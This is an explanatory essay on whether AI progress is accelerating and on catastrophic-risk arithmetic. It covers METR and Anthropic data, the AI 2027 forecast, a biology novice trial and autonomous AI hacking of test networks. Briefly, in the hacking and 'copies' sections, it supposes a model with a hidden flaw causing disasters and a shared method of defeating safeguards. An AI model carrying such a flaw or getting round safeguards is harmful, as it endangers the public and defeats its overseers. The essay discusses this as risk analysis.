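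METR's newest update uses much longer and more open-ended tasks. In its title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of these capabilities are still improving exponentially.

### Has progress at Anthropic doubled in speed?

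A second line of evidence comes from Anthropic's internal data, to which the company gave METR unusual access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026), METR concluded that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

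The published case for faster-than-exponential growth relies mainly on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index is roughly logarithmic, like a chess rating, so a straight line on it means exponential growth in the odds of solving a given problem. If the line becomes twice as steep and then stays straight, growth is still exponential, but at a faster rate. Growth would be super-exponential on this measure only if the line kept getting steeper.

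Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline for this comparison as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes it as the twelve months before October 2025. Either baseline already includes much of the faster growth that METR's time horizons show from 2024. If both findings are right, AI progress has sped up twice in about three years. Two speed-ups so close together could reflect a smooth acceleration, much as Robin Hanson's separate economic phases can resemble a single hyperbola.

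But the second break is harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that there was a one-time jump with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's more powerful line of models, and no other change in pace. That conclusion is hard to sustain when unreleased models are included. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the blogger dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the points quite well. That is still a substantial speed-up, but part of the measured doubling would be a single gain that may not recur.

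Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was confidential and could help competitors. The removed material includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Its conclusion deserves weight as the judgement of outside experts who saw the data, but nobody else can check how they derived the factor of two.

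### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

A doubling in the speed of overall progress implies that researchers are working much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted report, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

The first step separates software from hardware. AI capability depends on the amount of computing power used in training multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it, so their growth rates add up. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra growth. If software used to provide between half and two thirds of progress, it must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall rate. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.

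The second step separates labour from experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

software progress = labour^(1/2) × experiments^(1/2)

With a fixed supply of experiments, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that after several months the necessary gain in labour is about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

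The answer depends heavily on the equal weights. If labour had an exponent of one third instead of one half, the second step would require 8 to 27 times as much labour, and with an exponent of two thirds, about 3 to 5 times as much. No amount of extra labour would be enough if labour and experiments were perfect complements, as Whitfill and Wu's second model of AI companies nearly implied.

Cotra's tenfold figure is close to what Anthropic's staff report informally, that the company's internal models make them about 12 times as productive. This agreement provides only modest support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because people are bad at judging such effects. In a METR experiment in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Later data suggest that newer tools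 speed programmers up, but the experiment no longer works well because some programmers refuse to take part or withhold the tasks on which they expect AI to help most.

The pace of AI progress will keep rising only if better AI more than offsets the diminishing returns to research. Cotra calculates that, if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

### When every doubling takes 10% less time

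The best-known super-exponential forecast for AI came before this evidence. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drew on a model that extrapolated METR's time horizons. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes D months, the total time for all the doublings is:

D + 0.9D + 0.81D + … = D/(1 − 0.9) = 10D

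The horizon therefore becomes infinite after ten times the first doubling time. Between doublings, the curve is a hyperbola:

horizon at time t = starting horizon × (1 − t/10D)^(−6.6)

This corresponds to a returns exponent of about 1.15 in the simple growth equation. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes if the first doubling takes four months.

| Months | Constant four-month doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
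|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7 times | 6.6 times |
| 20 | 32 times | 96 times |
| 30 | 181 times | 9,100 times |
| 36 | 512 times | 3.8 million times |
| 40 | 1,024 times | infinite |

For most of the first year, the noise in METR's estimates would hide the difference between the columns. But the date of the singularity depends heavily on the assumed 10% shortening. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the singularity would come after 80 months, and if each were 15% shorter, it would come after 27 months.

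The pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the model in 2025. One of the main complaints was that the starting horizon hardly affects the result. On the curve in the table, a system that starts at one hour reaches a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in 27 months, and one that starts at one minute takes 33. On the plain exponential, the same 60-fold difference would cause a delay of nearly two years. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times shrink, and titotal argued that the forecasters had given little evidence for it. titotal also objected that the model fitted past data badly and that a widely shared graph did not show the model's actual output.

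The authors accepted part of this. The graph came up again that August, when GPT-5's results appeared. A commenter in the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that GPT-5's horizon at 80% reliability was 25 minutes, while the graph's super-exponential line reached four hours by the end of the year. Members of the AI Futures Project agreed that progress looked slower than in *AI 2027*. They apologised for the graph, which showed a simplified version of the model, and thought it fair for people to judge them by it. They had also found an error in how the model handled AI's contribution to research. Correcting it greatly improved the fit to past data but made the prediction for GPT-5 slightly worse. They still held that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the full model's main super-exponential path, and they were already building a replacement.

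There is a serious argument for shrinking doubling times, even if it doesn't justify a figure of 10%. The writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the planning and error correction needed for a task of several weeks may also be enough for one of several months. If so, later doublings require fewer new skills than earlier ones. Cotra adds that long projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one small fault, but most year-long software projects consist of many shorter pieces. A system that reliably managed 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size. Cotra suspects this won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well could itself take two months.

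The AI Futures Project changed its forecast again in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings at Anthropic imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance by November. The whole team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

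This revision doesn't depend on the 10% rule. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated several trends separately:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's judgement in choosing research | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | late 2027 |
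| Growth in the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The last three methods don't include any further acceleration from automated research, yet two of them still give a date in 2027. A fast enough exponential can therefore produce an early date without a singularity. But the methods are less independent than they look, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic, and METR's heavily redacted assessment influenced the authors more than any other source. The authors also investigated why their earlier model had failed, but reached no firm conclusion.

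### What AI agents achieve at work

Data from other companies point to lower capability. In *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's agents therefore had a nearly even chance of completing real tasks of about three hours, while the best models' horizons on METR's tests exceeded 16 hours, too long for those tests to measure.

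In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared such workplace data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% reliability. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. The horizons from *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as those at either company. Naam's reconstruction for the best model in September gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure. This implies that agents inside OpenAI reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

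The gap exists partly because each side measures something different. METR has always warned that its tasks are cleaner than real work, which depends on background knowledge and other people and rarely comes with an automatic score. The 80% standard also exaggerates the contrast. Some tasks at work are impossible for an agent because it lacks a file or a permission. If a quarter of tasks at work were like that, even a perfect agent could succeed at no more than 75% of them, so it would have no 80% horizon. Staff also tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which holds down the measured success rate.

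A constant ratio between benchmark and workplace horizons would delay the growth without changing its shape. If workplace horizons were 33 times shorter but doubled just as fast, they would be five doublings behind, or 20 months at four months per doubling. More importantly, Naam claims the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. That would be evidence against fast growth in useful capability, but it covers only four months at one company. According to the company's own figures, success on two-to-four-hour tasks has also doubled since March.

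Progress is also uneven across kinds of work. Models did poorly on the tasks in METR's November update that needed judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI capability, and according to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers. It is much harder to apply to questions such as which research direction to pursue, where a good answer may take months to recognise.

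AI research needs both kinds of ability, so slow progress in judgement would be the kind of bottleneck that Cunningham and colleagues expect. In an earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of agents' work for a similar reason, and noted that people still set its research priorities. METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. The two companies' agents may also differ in ability.

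### Does the answer depend on the scale?

Even perfect data would not fully settle whether capability is growing faster than exponentially, because the answer depends on the unit of measurement. Between March and October, OpenAI's success rate doubled from 23% to 46%, while its odds of success nearly tripled from 0.30 to 0.85. Neither ratio is the true amount of progress. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as a thermometer does. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an example, since equal steps on METR's graph are not equally hard for AI systems.

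Taking a logarithm can turn super-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth. But Ord points out that if a quantity has a singularity, meaning that it goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date. The singularity disappears, however, on a scale that has a maximum, such as a percentage.

Time horizons have this problem, because they behave somewhat like the time a machine runs before it fails. Suppose an AI system has a constant chance h of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then e^(−ht), the same formula as for surviving a constant hazard, and its 50% horizon is 0.69/h. If h halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. But suppose h starts at 10% an hour and falls by one percentage point each month. The horizon is about 7 hours at first, 14 after five months and 69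 after nine. After ten months it is infinite, because the system no longer makes fatal mistakes. Steady progress on one scale is a hyperbola on the other. (Real systems don't follow this formula closely. It implies that the 50% horizon is about three times the 80% horizon, while GPT-5's was more than five times as long.)

Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics for an infinity that comes from the choice of measurement. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the benchmark, however long they were. The system could still learn poorly from experience or lack creativity, and another system could be far better at harder problems. An infinite horizon also would not make the research loop infinitely fast, because the horizon measures how long a task the system can handle, not how fast it works.

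The date when an AI system can first carry out a specific piece of research, or a specific attack, doesn't depend on whether capability is measured in hours, odds or index points. These dates are more useful for modelling technological risk than the shape of a capability curve, because the hazard depends on what systems and their users can do.

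## Is the number of people able to cause a catastrophe multiplying?

More people can now do some of the work needed to cause a catastrophe, but nobody has counted how many could do all of it. The evidence for a steady exponential rise in that number is weak. It seems more likely to stay low for a long time and then jump. There is no clear sign of such a jump in biology so far, but one looks closer in hacking, because AI systems can now carry out whole attacks on test networks without human help.

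### The argument from price

In the models' second link, more people can buy dangerous equipment as it gets cheaper. Shovelain and Turchin use the Pareto law of wealth to argue that halving the price triples the number of buyers. With their exponent of 1.59, the number of buyers is proportional to 1/price^1.59, so cutting the price to a tenth multiplies that number by 39.

Suppose 1,000 Americans can afford a device at $10 million. The formula gives 39,000 buyers at $1 million, 1.5 million at $100,000 and 59 million at $10,000. At $1,000 it gives 2.3 billion, nearly seven times the country's population, so the tripling holds only while the device is a luxury.

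In biology, falling equipment prices may already have had most of their effect on the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a risk model from the research organisation GovAI, estimates that about 60% of Americans with laboratory biology doctorates or with science or engineering degrees could already afford the equipment to make a virus, as could about 30% of other Americans. Both figures are very uncertain, but if they are roughly right, further price falls could at most increase the number who can afford the equipment by two thirds in the first group and slightly more than triple it in the second.

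Buying equipment also doesn't give anyone the skill to use it. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy compares laboratory work to a trade that people learn almost by apprenticeship. He likens a protocol to a soufflé recipe, which not everyone can make work. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) calls it a myth that do-it-yourself biology will equip terrorists.

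Experts disagree about how large this barrier is. Some people Righetti interviewed thought even someone with a doctorate would struggle to reproduce a known virus outside their specialty, while others thought most novices could do it with online courses. The evidence that hands-on skill matters comes largely from case studies of the 1980s and 1990s, and laboratory procedures have become simpler since.

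An attacker also needs materials, a means of delivery and a way to find out whether the weapon works. A team can divide this work among specialists, but each recruit is another person who might refuse or go to the police. Organised groups can also fail. Righetti notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times to make biological agents and turned to the nerve gas sarin instead.

### How many people have the skills?

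Sotos uses counts of author names on scientific papers as a proxy for the number of people who could exploit some future genetic technique capable of ending civilisation. Sotos searched PubMed, an index of biomedical research, for papers on "genetic techniques" from 2008 to 2015 and found about 585,000 after removing letters, news and similar items. These papers carried 1,555,661 different author names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more papers.

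Authorship shows that someone took part in research, not that they could build a weapon. A paper on genetic testing, for example, may list the doctors who recruited the patients and the statisticians who analysed the results. Sotos calls the number a maximum because it counts authors who publish under several names more than once, but it also counts different people who share a name only once, which lowers the total. Sotos also accepts that far fewer people engineer organisms.

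The proxy is especially loose because Sotos defines a capable actor as one who controls the "full stack" of a technology, from obtaining the weapon to delivering it on a sufficient scale. By that standard, Sotos puts the present number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though nuclear weapon designs are comparatively well known. If each capable actor has a one in ten million chance of ending civilisation in a given year, the median lifetime of civilisation is about 3.5 million years with two actors, 700 years with 10,000, and 39 years with 180,000. Sotos thinks a few innovations could quickly raise the number to 10,000.

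A single count can't show how fast the number of capable people is growing, but training alone adds people too slowly to double it every two years. Righetti estimates that about 2,600 people a year complete a relevant laboratory doctorate in the United States, and that the working-age total is about 16 times that number. New graduates therefore add about 6% a year before retirements are subtracted, so the total would take at least 11 years to double. The same calculation for science and engineering degrees gives about 18 years. The number of capable actors could double every two years only if people without the training became able to do what trained people do.

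### Why a chain of steps produces jumps

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled how untrained people might become able to cause a biological disaster. In their model, an actor has to complete every step in a chain to cause one. Powerful actors, such as governments, are rare, while weak ones, such as hobbyists, are very common. An actor's chance of completing each step rises with its power along an S-shaped curve, and its overall chance of causing a disaster is the product of those chances.

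The effect appears in a simplified version where a million weak actors each have a 10% chance of completing each step and 100 strong actors each have a 90% chance. The table gives the number expected to succeed if all of them tried.

| Steps required | Weak actors who succeed | Strong actors who succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 35 | 35 |
| 5 | 10 | 59 | 69 |
| 4 | 100 | 66 | 166 |
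| 3 | 1,000 | 73 | 1,073 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 90 | 100,090 |

With ten steps, practically all the danger comes from the strong actors, although the weak ones outnumber them 10,000 to one. Removing five steps only doubles the total danger, but removing two more multiplies it by over 15, and nearly all the successful actors are then weak. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that a successful attacker would probably be a powerful one, but that weaker actors can quickly overtake them as the number of steps falls.

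When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance at each of four steps and a one in 10,000 chance at a fifth, for an overall chance of one in 160,000. If technology makes the four easier steps certain, the overall chance rises 16-fold. If it instead makes the hard step as easy as the others, the chance rises 5,000-fold, to one in 32. If novices cannot complete the hard step at all, progress on the other steps makes none of them capable. Cheaper sequencing or better scores on biology tests may therefore have little effect on the number of capable actors for years, and the number may then jump when the hardest step becomes feasible.

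The chain can also produce the exponential growth that Shovelain and Turchin assume, when barriers disappear at a steady rate. If five barriers each stop 99 people in 100, and one disappears every five years, the expected number of successes among a million people who try rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, 1, 100, 10,000 and finally a million. But 99% of the final total comes when the last barrier disappears, the early stages would not show up in any record of attacks, and growth ends when no barriers remain.

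Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that testing will remain a barrier to developing a biological agent with global consequences. On Montague's account, such an agent would have to be new to its defenders, and nobody can calculate from a new agent's design how it would spread, because that depends mostly on the environment. Developers would therefore have to run slow and expensive tests. Montague puts this step at tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones and expects neither AI nor better biotechnology to change that. If so, only a well-resourced group that set out to cause harm could succeed. Montague reads Sandberg and Nelson as saying that weak actors pose most of the danger, but their abstract limits this claim to short chains.

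If that is right, cheaper tools hardly increase the number of people who could end civilisation. But Montague arrived at the multiplier by reasoning, and it covers a thousandfold range. The argument also applies mainly to new agents. Montague expects known agents to be easier to contain because societies already have vaccines, tests and experience, but a known agent could still cause an epidemic, though one far short of extinction.

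### Does AI turn novices into capable actors?

The best direct evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

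AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was completing the three core tasks. Four people succeeded with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all this evidence after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A 1.4-fold rise in the number of capable novices would equal one year's growth in a model where the number doubles every two years.

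The trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants may also have used the models badly. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and people who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this.

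Other limits affect how far the result applies outside the laboratory. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a complete project. These choices probably made success more common than it would be for someone working alone. But AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025, so novices using current models would probably succeed more often than those in the trial. The trial is good evidence that models with high scores on biology tests did not turn novices into experts that summer, but weak evidence about novices today.

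Companies' own assessments cover newer models. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it made the same judgement about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

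Anthropic also placed Mythos 5.2 below the higher threshold in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden change. The successive judgements are hard to compare because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revised the definition of the higher threshold in August. Outsiders also have limited means of checking them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* says they depend on evaluations that need a lot of human work, and it found no automated test for the threshold newer than May.

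The lower threshold matters more for the number of capable actors, because it concerns people who could not otherwise make a weapon. But a model crosses it if it can "meaningfully help" those people, which doesn't show how many of them become capable. The number also depends on who has access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but the public gets Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Mythos.

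### Hacking without the expertise

Hacking requires no laboratory and little manual skill, so an AI system can pass its ability on to its users more directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long human experts would need for the hacking tasks that AI systems complete 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend predicted. An independent study by Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

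These figures show a speed-up but, like METR's, aren't enough to tell whether growth keeps accelerating. AISI had only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, and the best models completed nearly all of them. It limited how much text a model could process on each task because, without the limit, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model is left out, so the fast growth does not depend on a single result.

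AISI also tests whether models can complete whole attacks on simulated networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first to break into a small, weakly defended one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from December on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. When an attack requires a chain of steps, success rates can jump like this within a few model releases.

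Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds three important qualifications: AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. But the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. At that price, wealth hardly limits who could attempt such an attack, so the Pareto argument no longer matters. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre titled a 2026 publication on the change *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

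A time horizon can double every few months without the number of capable hackers growing as fast. While a system can do only part of an attack, its users must do the rest themselves. Once it can carry out the whole attack, everyone with unrestricted access becomes capable at about the same time. Safeguards and vetting can keep that group small for a while, but anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed models in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If the gap stays this short, developers' restrictions will delay the spread of a new ability by only about half a year.

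None of these tests measures the ability to cause a catastrophe. Breaking into one company's network falls far short of killing millions of people, and AISI notes that its results do not show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems. The number of people able to carry out a serious cyberattack may therefore be rising quickly, but the number able to cause a catastrophe is still unknown.

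### Would newcomers be as dangerous as experts?

The hazard rate also depends on how likely each capable actor is to cause a catastrophe, which may differ between newcomers and existing experts. Righetti models the risk that one person, or a very small group, starts an epidemic with an engineered virus. Righetti assumes that in a given year about 0.3 in a million people with laboratory doctorates would try, compared with 0.03 in a million science and engineering graduates and 0.01 in a million other people.

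Righetti then imagines that AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus and helps with planning, while nobody introduces new safeguards. The number of capable actors rises 11-fold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less likely to try. The average danger per capable actor falls by more than a third, even though Righetti assumes that easier methods would make people without doctorates twice as likely to try.

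These figures rest heavily on judgement. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance in the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13%. The six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave a median estimate of a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The central estimate of deaths in such an epidemic is 2.5 million, which is a catastrophe by some definitions but far from the end of civilisation. The scenario also describes a single large increase, so it gives no reason to expect similar increases every few years.

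Even if the average is lower, the mix of people who become capable could change in a more dangerous way. When a skill takes years to learn, nearly everyone who has it learned it for some purpose other than causing harm. If AI let people learn it in weeks, those who wanted to do harm could learn it just for that, and fewer of them would give up. Righetti estimates that of would-be attackers prepared to work for a month, about a third would continue for three months but only 8% for a year. By that estimate, cutting the time required from a year to three months would roughly quadruple the number who persisted.

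In Sotos's extreme case, one capable actor is certain to act, and the median lifetime of civilisation falls to zero however harmless everyone else is. When capability is easy to acquire, the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe matters much more than the number who could. This limits how far the hazard from deliberate attacks can grow. Once everyone with the motive is capable, spreading the technology further adds only people who would not use it to attack, although some of them might still have accidents.

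### Do copies of an AI system count as separate actors?

Sotos counts machine intelligences as capable actors if they control a technology that could end civilisation. Companies can run many thousands of copies of one AI model, so counting each copy would greatly increase the number of actors. But the survival formula assumes that actors are independent, and copies of one model are not, because they share the same flaws.

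Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model that has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw. The flaw would give each copy a 1% chance of causing a disaster within the year, and without it every copy is safe. Each copy's overall chance of causing a disaster is therefore one in 10,000. If 10,000 independent actors each had that chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. Because the copies share any flaw, the chance is only 1%, but if the flaw is present, about 100 copies would cause disasters.

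Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger about 60-fold here if one failure is enough for a catastrophe. If a catastrophe required 50 failures in the same year, assuming independence would make it look practically impossible, but the shared flaw would still have about a 1% chance of causing one. Shovelain and Turchin similarly suggest that many smaller disasters caused by people at the same time could amount to a global one.

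Sotos argues that letting p vary around its average always lowers a civilisation's chance of survival. This is true if p differs between actors. But if all actors share the same uncertain p, as copies of one model would, the uncertainty raises the chance of survival, because they may all be harmless.

For this kind of failure, the number of distinct models matters more than the number of copies. Doubling the copies in the example would leave the chance of a disaster at about 1%, but adding a second model with its own 1% chance of a flaw would nearly double it. Different companies' models are probably not fully independent either, because they are trained on much of the same text and their developers use similar methods.

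People who misuse AI systems have their own motives, so it makes more sense to count them separately. But they may all depend on defeating the same safeguards. If someone found and shared a reliable way to do this, many users could simultaneously become able to cause a catastrophe, without any change in the price of the technology or in the AI model.

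## Have recorded harms risen as fast as the technology?

In fields with long records, serious harm has mostly grown more slowly than use of the technology, and in some it has fallen. Money lost to online fraud is the main exception. But faster-than-exponential models also imply that past harm would be low, so these records are weaker evidence against them than they seem.

### Did damage follow the malware count?

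Shovelain and Turchin give computer viruses as an example of a danger that spread within a few years. They write that the number of viruses grew a thousandfold in the 1980s, starting from one a year, and that a million pieces of malware (malicious software) were appearing each day by the 2010s. They suggest that amateur biologists could follow the path of early hackers, who began by experimenting and later acted for revenge or income.

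The malware count grew exponentially for a time and then levelled off. AV-TEST, a German institute that collects malware, recorded 17.5 million new samples in 2010 and about 143 million in 2014, according to Softpedia's *Rough estimate is 12 million new variants per month*, which means the count doubled every 16 months. The security company G DATA (2017) reported that the yearly count fell in 2016 for the first time on record, from 144 million to 127 million. It rebounded in late 2017, when AV-TEST found twice as many new samples a month as a year earlier. AV-TEST's *Malware* page now gives a rate of over 450,000 a day, or about 164 million a year. An AV-TEST page from April 2022 gave the same rate, so either growth has stopped or AV-TEST has not updated the figure.

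The count is also a poor measure of danger. Most samples are small variations on existing malware, which criminals produce in bulk to get past antivirus software, as Graham Cluley explains in *AV-Test.org's malware count exceeds 22 million*. Better defences can therefore push the count up. The table compares the count with several measures of harm.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Change |
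|---|---|---|---|
| New malware samples worldwide | 127 million (2016) | about 164 million a year | up about 30% |
| Virus incidents, households in England and Wales | 1.2 million (year to March 2017) | at most 128,000 (year to June 2026) | down about 90% |
| All computer misuse, same households | 1.8 million | 817,000 | down 54% |
| Fraud, same households | 3.4 million | 4.5 million | up 34% |
| Losses reported to the FBI | $1.07 billion (2015) | $20.9 billion (2025) | up almost 20-fold |

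The household figures come from a survey by the UK's statistics office, the ONS, which includes crimes that victims never reported. The law firm Pinsent Masons says 66% of the computer misuse in the earlier year involved viruses. In the latest year, 689,000 of the 817,000 incidents were unauthorised access to personal information, which leaves at most 128,000 for viruses. Household infections therefore fell steeply while the malware count rose slightly. The remaining infections usually do little damage. The ONS reports that only 10% of infections in the year to March 2025 led to a financial loss. But the survey leaves out businesses, and computer misuse rose by 23% in the latest year.

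The FBI's figures look more like the steep models. Reported losses doubled about every 28 months between 2015 and 2025, close to the two-year doubling that Shovelain and Turchin assume. But the annual growth rate was falling by 2025, whereas faster-than-exponential growth would have made it rise. It averaged 35% over the period but was 33% in 2024, according to Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025), and 26% in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026).

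Very little of this money was lost to malware. Fraud made up 85% of the 2025 total, and more than half of all losses involved cryptocurrency. Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, accounted for only $32.3 million. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the FBI considers that figure too low because many victims leave out the cost of lost business. Complaints rose only about 3.5-fold in the decade, from 288,000 to just over a million, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. Most of the growth in losses therefore came from larger losses per complaint.

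Some of the rise also reflects growth in the amount of money people handle online. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, a 2019 comparison with figures from 2012, found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments. It also found that crimes that exist only because of computers cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while protection against cybercrime cost tens of dollars. Losses may therefore be low because of this spending, and might rise without it.

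### Flights, laboratories and nuclear alarms

Air travel has the best long record, and its harms have fallen both per flight and in total. Airlines made 1.8 million jet flights in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). The first generation of jets ended its service with a ten-year average of 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with 0.04 for the latest generation. The past decade had 22% more departures than the one before it but about half as many fatal accidents, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026).

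Deliberate interference with flights is growing much faster than accidents. The airline association IATA (2026) reports that incidents of GPS spoofing, in which false signals mislead an aircraft's navigation system, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. The increase has barely changed the accident rate, because aircraft have backup systems, but it suggests that a good record on accidents may not extend to attacks.

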